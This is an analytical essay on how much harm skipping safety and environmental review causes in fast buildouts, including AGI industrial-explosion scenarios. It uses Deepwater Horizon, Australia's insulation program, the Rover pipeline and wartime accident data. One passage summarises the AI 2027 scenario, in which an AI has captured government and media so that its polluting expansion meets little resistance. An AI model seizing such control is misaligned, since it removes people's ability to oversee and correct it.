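# What It Costs to Skip Safety and Environmental Review in a Rapid Buildout, and Whether Accidents Slow It Down

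## What review does and why fast-growth scenarios leave it out

Safety and environmental review is an outside check on whether a construction project endangers its workers, its neighbours or the land, air and water around it. A regulator or an inspector independent of the builder does the review before, during or after construction. Review can delay the first foundation at a large industrial site by a year or more, and governments in a hurry have often cut it back during a buildout (a large programme of construction at many sites at once). Some forecasts of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, software able to do the work that people do) go much further and leave review out, which is partly why factories, power plants and robots in these scenarios double in number every year or so.

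### Four kinds of review

Design approval and licensing cover a plant as designed. Engineers from outside the company check the drawings and calculations. For a chemical works with a large ammonia tank, this includes whether the tank wall is thick enough for the pressure, whether the relief valve can release gas fast enough, and whether the foundation would hold in an earthquake. Owners of the most hazardous plants, such as nuclear reactors, also need a licence to build or run them.

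Environmental assessment examines a project's effects outside its site. It covers where the wastewater goes, what the chimneys emit, who lives downwind, and whether another site would do less damage.

During construction, inspectors compare the work with the drawings, and much of this has to be done at a particular stage. For example, they need to check the size and position of the steel bars in a foundation before a crew pours the concrete, because the bars are hard to check afterward. Inspectors also check the site's cranes, trenches and scaffolds for dangers to workers.

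The last step is testing before operation. Crews fill tanks with water at more than their working pressure, set off the alarms, and cut the power to find out whether the pumps stop safely. Owners would do much of this testing anyway, because a plant that does not run earns nothing. The testing counts as review only if an outsider watches it or can reject the result.

A project that passes one of these checks can still fail the others. A well-designed tank can have bad welds, and a structurally sound tank can be built above a town's drinking water supply. It is therefore hard to judge a report that a project "skipped review" without knowing which check was skipped.

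The main law on environmental assessment in the United States is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. It requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of an action before they decide on it. If the effects may be significant, the agency writes a full study, called an environmental impact statement. If the effects are smaller or uncertain, it can write a shorter study, called an environmental assessment. It can also apply a categorical exclusion, which the U.S. Code defines as a category of actions that an agency "has determined normally does not significantly affect" the environment. The Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions* explains that such an action needs neither study unless there are extraordinary circumstances.

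An agency has to compile evidence before it can adopt its own exclusion, but Congress can write one into a statute without anyone finding that the projects are normally harmless. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of low risk, and anyone who relies on it should check where the exclusion came from. Under the U.S. Code, NEPA also doesn't cover non-federal projects with no or minimal federal funding or involvement, so a company that builds a factory with its own money on its own land may never have needed an impact statement. Where an exclusion does apply, it lifts only the environmental study, and other laws govern reactor licences, building inspections and pressure tests.

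### Bypassed and compressed review

Compressed review is the same check done in less time, with more staff or in parallel with other work. For example, if the rules require an outside engineer to check every weld on the ammonia tank and one engineer needs ten days, two can do it in five. Review is bypassed if the builder's own foreman signs the weld records instead, or if nobody checks the welds. The finished tank looks the same from the outside in either case, but compressing the review saves five days and bypassing it saves up to ten.

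Construction speed is therefore very weak evidence about safety. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. The difference could come from more crews, prefabricated parts, quick permits, or missing inspections. To tell which, one needs to know who inspected what, when, and whether they had the authority to stop the work.

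New laws often both speed up review and remove parts of it. The permitting bill that the US House of Representatives sent to President Trump on December 1, 2026 sets one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). A deadline speeds up review if the agency has enough staff to finish in time; otherwise, the study becomes less thorough. The bill also limits the scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*), which removes part of the check altogether. Many environmental advocates argue that the bill dangerously erodes safeguards. Renewables developers, oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, all lobbied for it or backed it. For estimating harm, the limits on scope deserve more attention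 than the deadlines.

### What the scenarios assume

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other, to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Review enters this calculation only as delay. Binder includes a construction lag, the time between committing materials to a project and the project producing anything. A long lag hurts a fast-growing economy badly, because steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows.

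Where the series sets these lags industry by industry, Binder models AGI as "eliminating regulatory time entirely" and cuts the physical work to the shortest times anyone has demonstrated. The remaining time is mostly for physical and chemical processes, such as hardening concrete, curing furnace linings, and the months a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work. Binder also keeps commissioning, when the owner tests a heavy industrial plant and brings it up to working order, at about a third of its present length, but leaves no time for outside review.

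It is unclear whether zero review time means that the checks are gone or that they still happen but take no time, with AI reviewers working alongside the designers. The growth rate is the same either way, which is presumably why a growth model can leave the question open, but the number of people hurt would depend on which is true. Oddly, the same part of the series lists Federal Aviation Administration certification of aircraft as one limit on how much cheaper engineers could make each type of machine. So at least one regulator still constrains designs in this economy, even though its procedures take no time.

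Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates a similar speed with a rougher method. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half that of their physical capital, which suggests that the capital could replicate itself in two years, or in one year or less if very capable AI managed it. As a cross-check, Davidson and Hadshar consider a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly lengthens this to between one and two years, and savings on human cognitive labor shorten it to about one. They describe these estimates as tentative, and at one point in the appendix they give "a few years" for the first doublings instead.

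Neither of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations includes a term for review. They mention regulation as one of several factors that will decide how quickly factories adopt AI-directed human labour, the stage before robots take over the work. They expect "very large cost penalties" for building in weeks what now takes a year or two, but they count those penalties only in money.

The plainest statement that review is left out is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about an AI race with two endings. In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 for new factories and laboratories, where an AI does the planning and "red tape is waived". By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and on their own they would double in about a year. The scenario does not specify which rules count as "red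 tape". The term could cover only permits, or it could cover every safety check on equipment such as an ammonia tank.

In the same story, factories bypass review, but medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration, at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". Even with this compressed review, the drugs arrive weekly.

*AI 2027* is also the only one of these works to describe a consequence of the waiver. By early 2030 the robot economy is "growing too fast to avoid pollution", and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that its spread into places where people live would have met resistance earlier. It meets little because the AI has by then captured government and the media. This is a strong political assumption, and it does not hold for a buildout that begins under an ordinary government, with newspapers and courts.

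All of these scenarios also have people working on building sites at the start. In *AI 2027*, high wages draw displaced workers to the zones, where an AI instructs them through augmented-reality glasses in every detail of factory construction. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage with lots of people doing physical labour. Binder thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. Review may well disappear while a great many people, some of them new to the trade, are doing work that could injure them.

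### Why they leave it out

Fast-growth scenarios leave out review partly because of what they are meant to calculate. Binder is trying to find the maximum rate at which an economy could reproduce itself with present methods, which makes it reasonable to leave out any step that the laws of nature do not require. The result is misleading if a reader treats it as a forecast.

The other part is an argument about competition. Binder grants that regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment", but argues that if one US state forbids the robots, the buildout will move next door, and if one country forbids them, another will collect the profit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, similarly holds that slower paths generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. Sceptics give regulation more weight. Scott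 Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics see rules and factory build times as bottlenecks that would spread the whole process over decades.

Competition gives good reason to think that someone would build with few rules, but it doesn't show that building without checks is faster over the whole buildout. If an explosion at one plant shuts down forty others, the permissive country loses part of the lead it gained by skipping checks. The size of that lead is also unclear. Even with construction delays included, Binder finds a doubling time well under two years, and Forethought, introducing an interview with him, describes roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". If that is right, review slows growth modestly. A few extra months per doubling add up over a decade, but they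 are a weaker reason to waive all checks than the scenarios might suggest.

The growth models also have a gap that makes the case for skipping review look stronger than it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its figures for how fast machines and buildings wear out on the ages at which American owners have retired them. Those owners mostly built under codes, permits and inspections. The calculation therefore removes the time that review takes but keeps the durability of plants that went through it. How much difference this makes depends on how many more plants would burn, crack or close early without the checks, and the tables have no data on that.

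### The estimate, and an example to carry through it

What harm results when a buildout skips review? Does that harm delay the buildout, perhaps by as much time as skipping review saved?

The estimate begins with a list of the checks that the builders skipped and what each would have caught. The next step is to measure exposure, the amount of risky activity, in worker-years or reactor-years. Multiplying exposure by the accident rate gives the expected number of accidents, but only the added risk, the part of the rate caused by skipping review, counts here. The estimate also includes latent harm, such as cancers or contaminated groundwater that appear years later, and the chance of a rare disaster or of a common defect, one flaw repeated in every unit of the same design. Converting this harm into lost time means estimating how likely an accident at one site is to cause a halt at many, how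 long the halt would last, and whether new rules, redesign or opposition would cause a lasting slowdown afterwards. The months lost are then compared with the months saved by skipping review.

In a hypothetical buildout of 100 large industrial sites, each with 2,000 workers for one year, the builders skip a review that would have taken 12 months. That length matches the shorter of the two deadlines in the American permitting bill. The exposure is 100 × 2,000 × 1 = 200,000 worker-years, so each additional death per 100,000 worker-years means two more deaths across the programme. Additional deaths are those beyond the number expected at the same 100 sites after a proper review.

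Skipping review lets all 100 sites start together 12 months earlier, a gain of 1,200 site-months. A three-month halt at every site would lose 300 site-months, a quarter of the gain, while the same halt at ten sites would lose 30. If the sites' output went into building more sites, and capacity doubled every year, starting 12 months earlier would mean twice the capacity at any later date, which is why skipping review is so tempting.

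But skipping the review saves the full 12 months only if no other work could have gone on during it. Builders who can order equipment, train crews and clear the ground during the review lose less time to it. If half of the review overlaps with such work, skipping it saves six months, and the three-month halt cancels half of that saving.

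## List the checks removed and what each would have caught

Builders who skip review usually skip some checks and keep others. For each check on the list of missing ones, the estimator asks four questions:

1. What hazard does it cover?
2. Would it have found the fault?
3. Does another check cover the same hazard?
4. Would anyone have acted on the finding?

Past accidents are the best place to practise, because investigators have already worked out what failed. A missing check was irrelevant to an accident if it covered a different hazard. It would have missed the fault if it covered the right hazard too superficially or at the wrong time. In other cases, the check would have found the fault, but managers would have carried on regardless. Only the remaining accidents, where the check would have caught the fault and somebody would have fixed it, count toward the added risk.

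The question about other checks matters because checks overlap. In an invented example, 100 welds on ammonia tanks are dangerous. Outside inspectors find 80 of them, and the builders repair nine in ten of those, which leaves 28. A high-pressure water test then exposes half of the remaining bad welds, so 14 go into service. Without the inspection, 50 go into service, an increase of 36. Without the pressure test, 28 do, an increase of 14. Without either, all 100 do, an increase of 86. An estimator who adds up the harm from dropping each check separately will therefore underestimate the harm from a buildout that waives them all at once.

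### Deepwater Horizon

People often cite the Deepwater Horizon accident as a consequence of a categorical exclusion. On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig's crew lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas rushed up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential inquiry, estimated the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars. The government also halted deepwater drilling across the Gulf, including on rigs unconnected to BP's well. The moratorium lasted from late May to October 12, 2010, and regulators did not issue the first new permit for the kind of drilling it had stopped until the end of February 2011.

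The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's exploration plan for the well under a categorical exclusion in April 2009, after two brief reviews, according to the White House. The agency had already written an environmental impact statement in 2007 for a series of lease sales covering more than 87 million acres, and then a shorter assessment for the sale in which BP leased the site. Because of the exclusion, it did not study this particular well or what a blowout there would do. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* notes that the same project would probably have had closer environmental scrutiny in the eastern Gulf.

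The Commission's chapter on the causes, *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, makes it very doubtful that a full study would have prevented the blowout. BP and its contractors made most of the important decisions in the two weeks before the explosion, a year after the exclusion.

To finish the well, the crew had to line its lowest part with steel pipe and pump cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock to keep the oil and gas in. The job was delicate because the rock had already cracked under the pressure of the drilling mud on April 9. BP used six centralizers, devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it, although a simulation by an engineer at Halliburton, the cementing contractor, indicated that the pipe needed more. Several of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had found the cement mixture unstable, and the company may have pumped it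 before having any result showing it was stable. BP then sent home the team that could have measured the quality of the finished cement.

*Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) recounts that the crew mistakenly decided the cementing had succeeded and went on to a negative-pressure test. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure in the well by replacing some of the heavy mud with lighter seawater, then watches whether anything flows in. The readings repeatedly showed that oil and gas were flowing in, but the men on the rig found other explanations. Following BP's plan, they then replaced more of the mud with seawater before putting a second barrier in the well. They missed further warnings that evening. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well.

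An environmental study written in 2009 would not have dealt with any of this, since BP's engineers didn't argue about centralizers until the following April. The exclusion therefore had no bearing on the blowout or the 11 deaths.

The size of the spill is harder to classify, because a study of the site could have covered that hazard, though the agency's record suggests it would have done so badly. The earlier, larger studies contained only "the most minimal and optimistic analysis" of a possible spill, according to Legal Planet's *Heads in sand, oil in water* (2010). The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* reports that three of those studies had concluded that a massive spill was unlikely. The law also gave the agency at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. A full study by the same people would probably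 have called a massive spill unlikely again and missed the problem.

An analysis of catastrophic spills could have revealed before the accident what the Commission found after it, that neither industry nor government was ready to contain a blowout at such depth. An impact statement could not have forced anyone to buy the containment equipment, though. After the accident, the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) recommended that agencies analyze such spills even when they are improbable. The Department of the Interior also stopped using exclusions for similar deepwater drilling and said it would not resume using them when the moratorium ended.

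The checks that could have prevented the blowout were engineering checks, and the government barely made them. MMS rules normally required the cement plug BP planned to leave in the well to sit no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On April 16 BP asked to put it 3,300 feet down, which meant replacing much more of the heavy mud with seawater. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. BP's specialist for the equipment that supposedly required such a deep plug had recommended about 1,300 feet. The agency formally reviewed the change, but so quickly and with so few questions that an estimator should count the review as bypassed.

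No rule required a negative-pressure test, and the regulations had few requirements for testing cement. A list of waived checks would miss these gaps, because a check that was never required cannot be waived. The list should therefore also include checks that the work needs but the rules do not yet require. A buildout that uses new kinds of machines or sites is likely to need many such checks.

Adding reviewers does little good if the people in charge of the schedule can set aside their findings, as happened with the centralizers at Macondo. Two BP managers accepted Halliburton's simulation and had 15 more centralizers flown to the rig. The leader of BP's wells team objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to install, and BP left them out. The Commission could not establish whether this contributed directly to the blowout, but it lists nine decisions that raised the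 risk at Macondo. All nine had a less risky alternative, and seven saved time.

### The Home Insulation Program

In February 2009 the Australian government launched a program of about A$2.7 billion to insulate homes and stimulate the economy. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reports that three installers were electrocuted and a fourth died of heat exhaustion. There were also 224 house fires. The government closed the program on February 19, 2010, and a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in 2014.

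Most of Australia had never licensed insulation installers. Only South Australia did, according to a Royal Commission passage quoted by Crikey. Elsewhere, installers had to follow general workplace safety law but no rules specific to their trade. That may have been tolerable while the trade was small. But SBS reports that the inquiry found the program brought in large numbers of inexperienced workers, and that many of their employers were also new to insulation. The government greatly increased the number of people exposed to risk without adding a check to protect them.

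The electrical trade had warned in 2009 that foil insulation fixed with metal staples could electrocute installers, as it had in New Zealand. The Commissioner, Ian Hanger, criticized the decision to allow foil. Opposition politicians claimed that Prime Minister Kevin Rudd and his environment minister had received several personal warnings, but the inquiry did not confirm this, according to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*. The environment department had little experience running such a program and relied on an outside consultant for advice on risk.

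One more warning probably would not have led to quick action, since the program ran for another four months after the first installer died in October 2009. A licensing requirement works even if no minister reads the warnings, because an untrained installer cannot legally start work without a licence. Licensing with proper training would have caught the fault behind the electrocutions. It is less certain that it would have prevented the death from heat exhaustion, since general safety law already covered work in hot roofs and training in electrical hazards would not have helped.

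Hanger found that none of the four would have died "had the HIP been properly designed and implemented" (quoted in The Conversation's *Tragic accidents by design*). The absence of deaths in South Australia is very weak evidence for licensing, because the state has only about 7% of Australia's population. If the deaths had fallen at random, there would still have been roughly a three-in-four chance that none happened there. Menadue, in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, argues that one proposed reform, paying homeowners instead of contractors, would not have saved anyone if the homeowners had hired the same firms.

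People have long disputed whether the program was unusually dangerous or just very large. Independent Australia's *HIP Royal Commission submission Part 5*, which defends the program, counts 1,108,151 installations and calculates a rate of 3.61 deaths per million. It points out that nobody knows the rate before the program. In the preceding four years, 417 Australian tradespeople and labourers died at work, but the statistics do not show how many were installing insulation.

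Critics also cite the total of 224 fires. Defenders reply that a program this size would produce a lot of fires even if each installation was as safe as before, and some have argued that the rate fell. Dividing the fires by the installations gives about 20 fires per 100,000 homes, so the rate rose only if it was lower than that before 2009. A fair comparison would count fires over the same number of months after each installation. Homes insulated years earlier had more time to catch fire, so comparing all their fires before 2009 with those from one year's new installations would make the old rate look too high.

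Even a good answer to this question would not show how much harm the missing check caused. Most states had no licensing before 2009 either, so the earlier rate was that of a poorly supervised trade. The program could have been no more dangerous than earlier work and still have killed people whom proper training would have saved. The added risk is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with a proper review. Hanger's finding is about that difference, whereas the defenders compare the program with earlier work.

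### A reviewed project that spilled anyway

Rover is a 711-mile gas pipeline that crosses Ohio. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed the project and issued a certificate with conditions on how to build it. Construction began soon after, with the first phase due to open in July 2017 and the second in November, according to Industrial Info's *Here's Drilling Mud in Your Eye*. In April 2017, as crews bored a tunnel for the pipe under the Tuscarawas River, about two million gallons of drilling fluid escaped into a wetland, according to LaFleur and Honorable's *Joint Statement* (2017). The fluid, a clay mud that crews pump through the hole as they drill, covered 6.5 acres.

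FERC's investigators later alleged that the company had routinely added diesel and other unapproved substances to the mud, had not monitored the area properly, and had broken the terms of its certificate. They proposed a $40 million penalty. If they were right, the review had covered the correct hazard, but the company's managers overruled its findings.

Ohio's environmental agency attributed the spill to pressure that built up as the hole lost fluid, according to Argus Media's *Ohio EPA warns of potential Rover spills*. An inspector at the site could have watched for such losses, and the agency later asked for daily updates that included an outside monitor's observations. The fast schedule may have encouraged the crews to keep going, but nobody has shown that it caused the spill. Rover shows that an impact study done before construction is a poor substitute for inspection during construction.

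The spill also delayed the project. In May 2017 FERC barred the company from starting any new drilling of this kind, though it could continue the drilling already under way (Oil & Gas Journal, *Ohio EPA concerns lead FERC to partially halt work on Rover Pipeline*, 2017). The ban lasted about six months at new sites in Ohio, and FERC let all the drilling resume in December. Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Finalizes New HDD Guidelines 2 Yrs After Rover Pipe Incident* reports that soon afterward another 200,000 gallons of mud went missing at the same river crossing. Part of the pipeline opened in August 2017, a month late, and the company at that point planned to open the rest by the end of March 2018, four months late. Soil erosion, the illegal destruction of a historic building and public opposition also contributed to the delays.

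Ohio had wanted to move the route but lacked the power, according to *Following Spills, Ohio Wants to Reroute the Rover Pipeline*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council. This is another reason to ask who can act on a finding, since a state inspector who correctly identifies a bad river crossing cannot prevent a spill there if only a federal agency can change the route.

### Correcting for the choice of disasters

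Macondo, the insulation program and Rover are well documented because they went wrong. Studying only such cases can show what share of disasters followed a missing or ignored check, but the estimate requires knowing how often a missing check leads to a disaster. MMS routinely applied categorical exclusions to exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, and nearly all of those wells were drilled without a blowout. Calculating the rate requires counting every project that had the same waiver, including the ones nobody wrote about.

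The floating gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, on Germany's North Sea coast, is an example of a fast project without a disaster. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany passed a law to speed up imports of liquefied natural gas, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022). It exempted terminals like this one from environmental impact assessment. According to the energy company Uniper, the local authority worked at eight times its normal speed to approve the start of construction (Global Construction Review's *'Free from Russia's grip'*). The terminal opened that December and was still operating in July 2026, alongside a second one (Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *LNG-Standort Wilhelmshaven* (2026)).

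But Wilhelmshaven kept most of its safety checks. The permit, Niedersachsen's *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2022), covers fire protection, safety equipment and control systems, and limits how long the terminal may operate. The state mining authority approved the connecting pipeline separately. Courts could still hear objections to terminals under the new law. In November 2024 Germany's highest administrative court upheld the permit for another terminal, at Lubmin, and found no safety risks, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represented the operator.

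The permit is dated December 16, 2022, one day before the opening, so the authority was still reviewing the terminal while crews were building it. Ziehm (2023), in a legal opinion for the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, objects that this early start lets builders make a project hard to reverse before anyone has properly assessed its effects. Ziehm also argues that the exemption from environmental assessment breaks European law. The assessment would have covered effects on the sea and its wildlife, where damage can build up for years without an accident. More than three and a half years without a disaster is therefore decent evidence that the remaining safety checks worked, but weak evidence that the environmental waiver did no harm.

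The repair of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia was faster still. On June 11, 2023, a tanker truck caught fire under a bridge and destroyed it. Optimistic forecasts were that a temporary road would take six weeks, but it opened in 12 days (Institute for Progress' *Can I-95's Repairs Teach Us to Build Faster?* (2023)). Insurance Journal's *'Small Miracle'* (2023) credits contracts without competitive bidding, crews working around the clock, and a federal promise to pay. The contractor filled the gap with a lightweight material made from recycled glass and paved over it, rather than building a new bridge at once. The permanent repair took less than a year.

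The Pennsylvania Governor's Office says the state sped up permits while maintaining safety standards, but also that it waived some bureaucratic requirements completely. The engineering checks stayed in place. Benesch's *Bridge Collapse Temporary Roadway & Permanent Bridge Replacement* (2025) reports that engineers made a visual and hands-on inspection of the neighbouring southbound bridge on the day of the fire. Soot hid much of the steel and the engineers could not check the connections for cracks, so crews demolished that bridge too. AASHTO Journal's *PennDOT Celebrates Permanent Fixes to I-95 Damage* reports that federal highway engineers advised on the temporary road.

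The job was also unusually easy to review because the road already existed, so there was no new route to choose and little new land to disturb. The American Prospect (2023) concludes that the repair shows "not much" about building new highways, which seems right. The waived requirements probably had no bearing on the dangers of this work, but the same waivers could do much more harm on a new site.

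Two successes cannot establish a low rate of disaster. If every fast project had the same chance of a disaster, two projects without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance up to about 78%. It would take about 300 projects without a disaster to bring that limit down to 1%. Wilhelmshaven and I-95 are also famous because they went well, so, like Macondo, they are not a random sample. They are useful mainly for showing which checks a builder can keep while moving very fast.

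### Does NEPA review prevent harm?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the review that American builders most often want to avoid, but there is little direct evidence on whether that review prevents harm. The law sets no limit on environmental damage. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) explains that agencies must take a "hard look" at a project's effects but may then approve it anyway. NEPA can therefore prevent harm only if the study changes someone's mind or a court orders the agency to redo it.

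Environmental review sometimes changes a plan. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers wanted to dredge Bolinas Lagoon in California to stop it from silting up, but the review found that dredging would increase the silting (NRDC's *Why Is the National Environmental Policy Act So Important?*). The review covered the right hazard and found the fault before work began, so it belongs with the checks that catch something. But an advocacy group chose this case because it was a success, so, like a set of cases chosen because they were disasters, it doesn't show how often reviews catch faults.

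*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental* (2025) used data science to examine 108 impact statement processes and concludes that public comments affect what agencies decide, contrary to the complaint that the process is slow and changes little. This is the strongest recent support for NEPA because it draws on many cases rather than a few selected anecdotes. Still, a changed decision does not necessarily prevent harm. An agency might move a road to avoid a wetland or to please a landowner, and only the first change reduces the damage.

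Critics have better figures, but mostly about delay. In The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, the median project that opponents challenged in court under NEPA spent a year and seven months in legal proceedings. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in only 26% of rulings. A law firm's article, *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026), cites an earlier Breakthrough study in which lawsuits delayed challenged projects by an average of 4.2 years. A few very long cases may explain part of the gap, because they raise an average much more than a median; in *The Procedural Hangover*, 7% of projects were in litigation for more than six years. The median and the average both cover only projects challenged in court, so they do not show the typical delay for a project that goes through NEPA.

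The 26% is also a poor measure of harm, because a court can reject a study over a missing step even if the project is harmless, and can uphold an adequate study of a very damaging project.

Some of the costs of review never appear in court records. Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* argues that uncertainty about review stops developers from proposing useful projects, though it concedes there is little data on this. Legal Planet's *What are the benefits of NEPA?* (2025) adds that NEPA discourages any action with large environmental impacts, even one with larger environmental benefits, such as building clean power or clearing brush that could feed a forest fire. If skipping review lets a solar farm start operating years earlier, the estimate should also count the pollution avoided.

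Defenders dispute that NEPA is the main cause of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform presents a review of more than 40 papers and reports and concludes that blaming NEPA misrepresents what happens in practice. The Revelator, an environmental news site, says that critics in all three branches of government have offered no empirical support for blaming it. That claim goes too far, given the Breakthrough figures, but those figures do not show that most projects would have been built much sooner without NEPA. If defenders are right, skipping the review saves less time than supporters of skipping it expect.

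*Price of Speed*, a legal commentary on the 2025 cutbacks to NEPA by the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and Congress, argues that they weaken safeguards without guaranteeing the public anything in return. The evidence does not settle whether this is true. Both sides can show that NEPA changes what gets built and when, but neither has measured how much damage it prevents. Legal Planet points out that measuring this would require knowing what agencies would have decided without the law, and their habits have adapted to it over five decades. The estimate should include this unmeasured benefit as a wide range rather than as zero.

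Skipping environmental assessment adds little to the risk of worker injuries, because the assessment mostly covers other hazards. If the builders in the hypothetical buildout of 100 sites drop only the environmental study and keep design approval, site inspection and testing, the 200,000 worker-years of exposure carry almost no added risk of death, and the estimate should concentrate on pollution and badly chosen sites. If they also drop site inspection, every one of those worker-years carries some added risk.

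## Estimate how far haste and missing inspection raise accident rates

In 2023, 1,075 American construction workers died on the job, the most since 2011. But the death rate was the same as the year before, at 9.6 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the trade news site Construction Dive (2024). Deaths rose because more work was being done, not because it had become more dangerous.

A buildout adds deaths just by adding workers and hours, so only deaths from a higher accident rate can be attributed to skipping review. Haste can raise that rate through untrained workers, long shifts and tight schedules, and a lack of inspection can raise it too. The best evidence on haste comes from the Second World War, and the best evidence on inspection comes from California and China.

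### The toll and the rate can move apart

*Work Injuries in the United States During 1943* (Kossoris, 1944), written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimates that about 2,414,000 workers suffered disabling injuries that year, 18,400 of them fatal. The Bureau calls an injury disabling if it kills, does permanent damage, or keeps the worker off the job for at least a day afterward. Injuries in manufacturing rose by 26% from 1942, but hours worked rose almost as much, so the injury rate rose only from 19.9 to 20.0 per million hours. At that rate, about one full-time factory worker in 25 has a disabling injury each year.

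Kossoris (1945), in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944*, estimated that construction injuries fell from 260,100 to 99,600 in 1944, because the country had almost stopped building highways and heavy structures. Among the firms that reported to the Bureau, the injury rate rose slightly, from 26.1 to 27.7 per million hours, so the lower toll is not evidence that building work had become safer.

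Hours worked are a better unit of exposure than the number of workers for a programme with long shifts, because injuries per worker rise with longer hours even if each hour is as safe as before. Employees of the factories that reported to Kossoris in 1943 averaged nearly 2,300 hours, about 14% more than a standard 2,000-hour year. American fatality rates now use full-time-equivalent workers, which solves most of this problem.

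Injuries can also be measured per unit of output. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1950* (McElroy and Barker, 1952) reports that beehive coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, ran on many more days in 1950 with almost the same number of workers, and hours worked rose by 45%. Injuries per million hours rose by 38%, but injuries per ton of coke rose by only 18%, because each hour of work also produced more. If a buildout has to deliver a fixed number of factories, injuries per factory is the better measure, and haste may do less harm by that measure than the hourly rate suggests.

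### Haste in American war plants

The Bureau's index of factory injury rates starts in 1926. The rate rose in the first years of the war, did not change in 1943, and fell by 8% in 1944, to 18.4 injuries per million hours. On its face, this is a mild result for a country building and converting factories so quickly.

The rate stayed flat, but it might have fallen without the war, so haste may still have done harm. By 1950 the rate was 14.7, and the 1943 rate was 36% higher than that. Part of the difference must be ordinary progress over seven years, and the Bureau also reclassified industries in between, so 36% is a loose upper limit on how much the wartime rush raised the rate in the average factory.

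Fishback and Jaworski (2014), in *Health on the Home Front*, came closer to isolating the effect. They collected new data on industrial accidents and infant deaths and compared places where war plants opened or expanded with places where they did not. This comparison helps separate the effect of the plants from national improvements in safety, which reached both groups. A plant opening or expansion was associated with a 16% rise in the incidence of industrial accidents and with seven more infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1942. Conditions recovered quickly after 1945.

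The 16% is the most useful single figure for haste, but it is an association, and the places that got war plants may have differed from others in ways that also affected accidents. It also measures haste only if "incidence" means accidents per worker. If it means accidents per town, some of the increase comes from having more workers, and the effect on the accident rate is smaller than 16%.

The figure is lower for construction, the industry that matters most here. In 1950 American building activity was at a record high for most of the year. McElroy and Barker explain that higher employment meant more hours of exposure, while the faster tempo of work tended to raise the injury rate. But the rate rose only from 39.9 to 41.0 injuries per million hours, or about 3%. The rate for coke ovens rose 38%, and their increase in injuries per million hours was the largest among the 164 manufacturing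 industries for which the Bureau calculated rates. In 68 of those industries the rate hardly changed, and in 34 it fell significantly. A reasonable range for the effect of haste is therefore 3% to 38%, with 16% as a middle value.

Averages like these hide the worst accidents. Moran (1992), in *Explosive Accident Summary*, counted 667 explosions and fires in the plants and depots that made and stored American ammunition during the war, which together killed 314 people. The count leaves out explosions on ships, such as the one at Port Chicago. Moran does not divide the count by hours worked or tons produced, so it does not give an accident rate.

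Explosions and fires rose from 95 in 1942 to 268 in 1944, but deaths fell from 148 to 53, or from 1.6 per incident to 0.2. Better reporting of small fires may explain some of the drop in deaths per incident, but the plants had also changed. Two melt towers, where crews melted explosive to pour into shells, blew up at the Iowa Ordnance Plant within three months and killed 35 people. Engineers then examined the towers at every plant and made hundreds of changes. An explosion at the Elwood plant killed 49 people in June 1942, and only four more died there during the rest of the war.

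### Why haste hurts people

The National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front* lists the causes of wartime accidents. Experienced foremen left for the front, and many of their replacements had never worked in a factory. Managers crowded new machines into old buildings. Plants ran two or three shifts a day, which strained hastily converted machines and left little time for maintenance. Some companies also became lax about enforcing safety codes.

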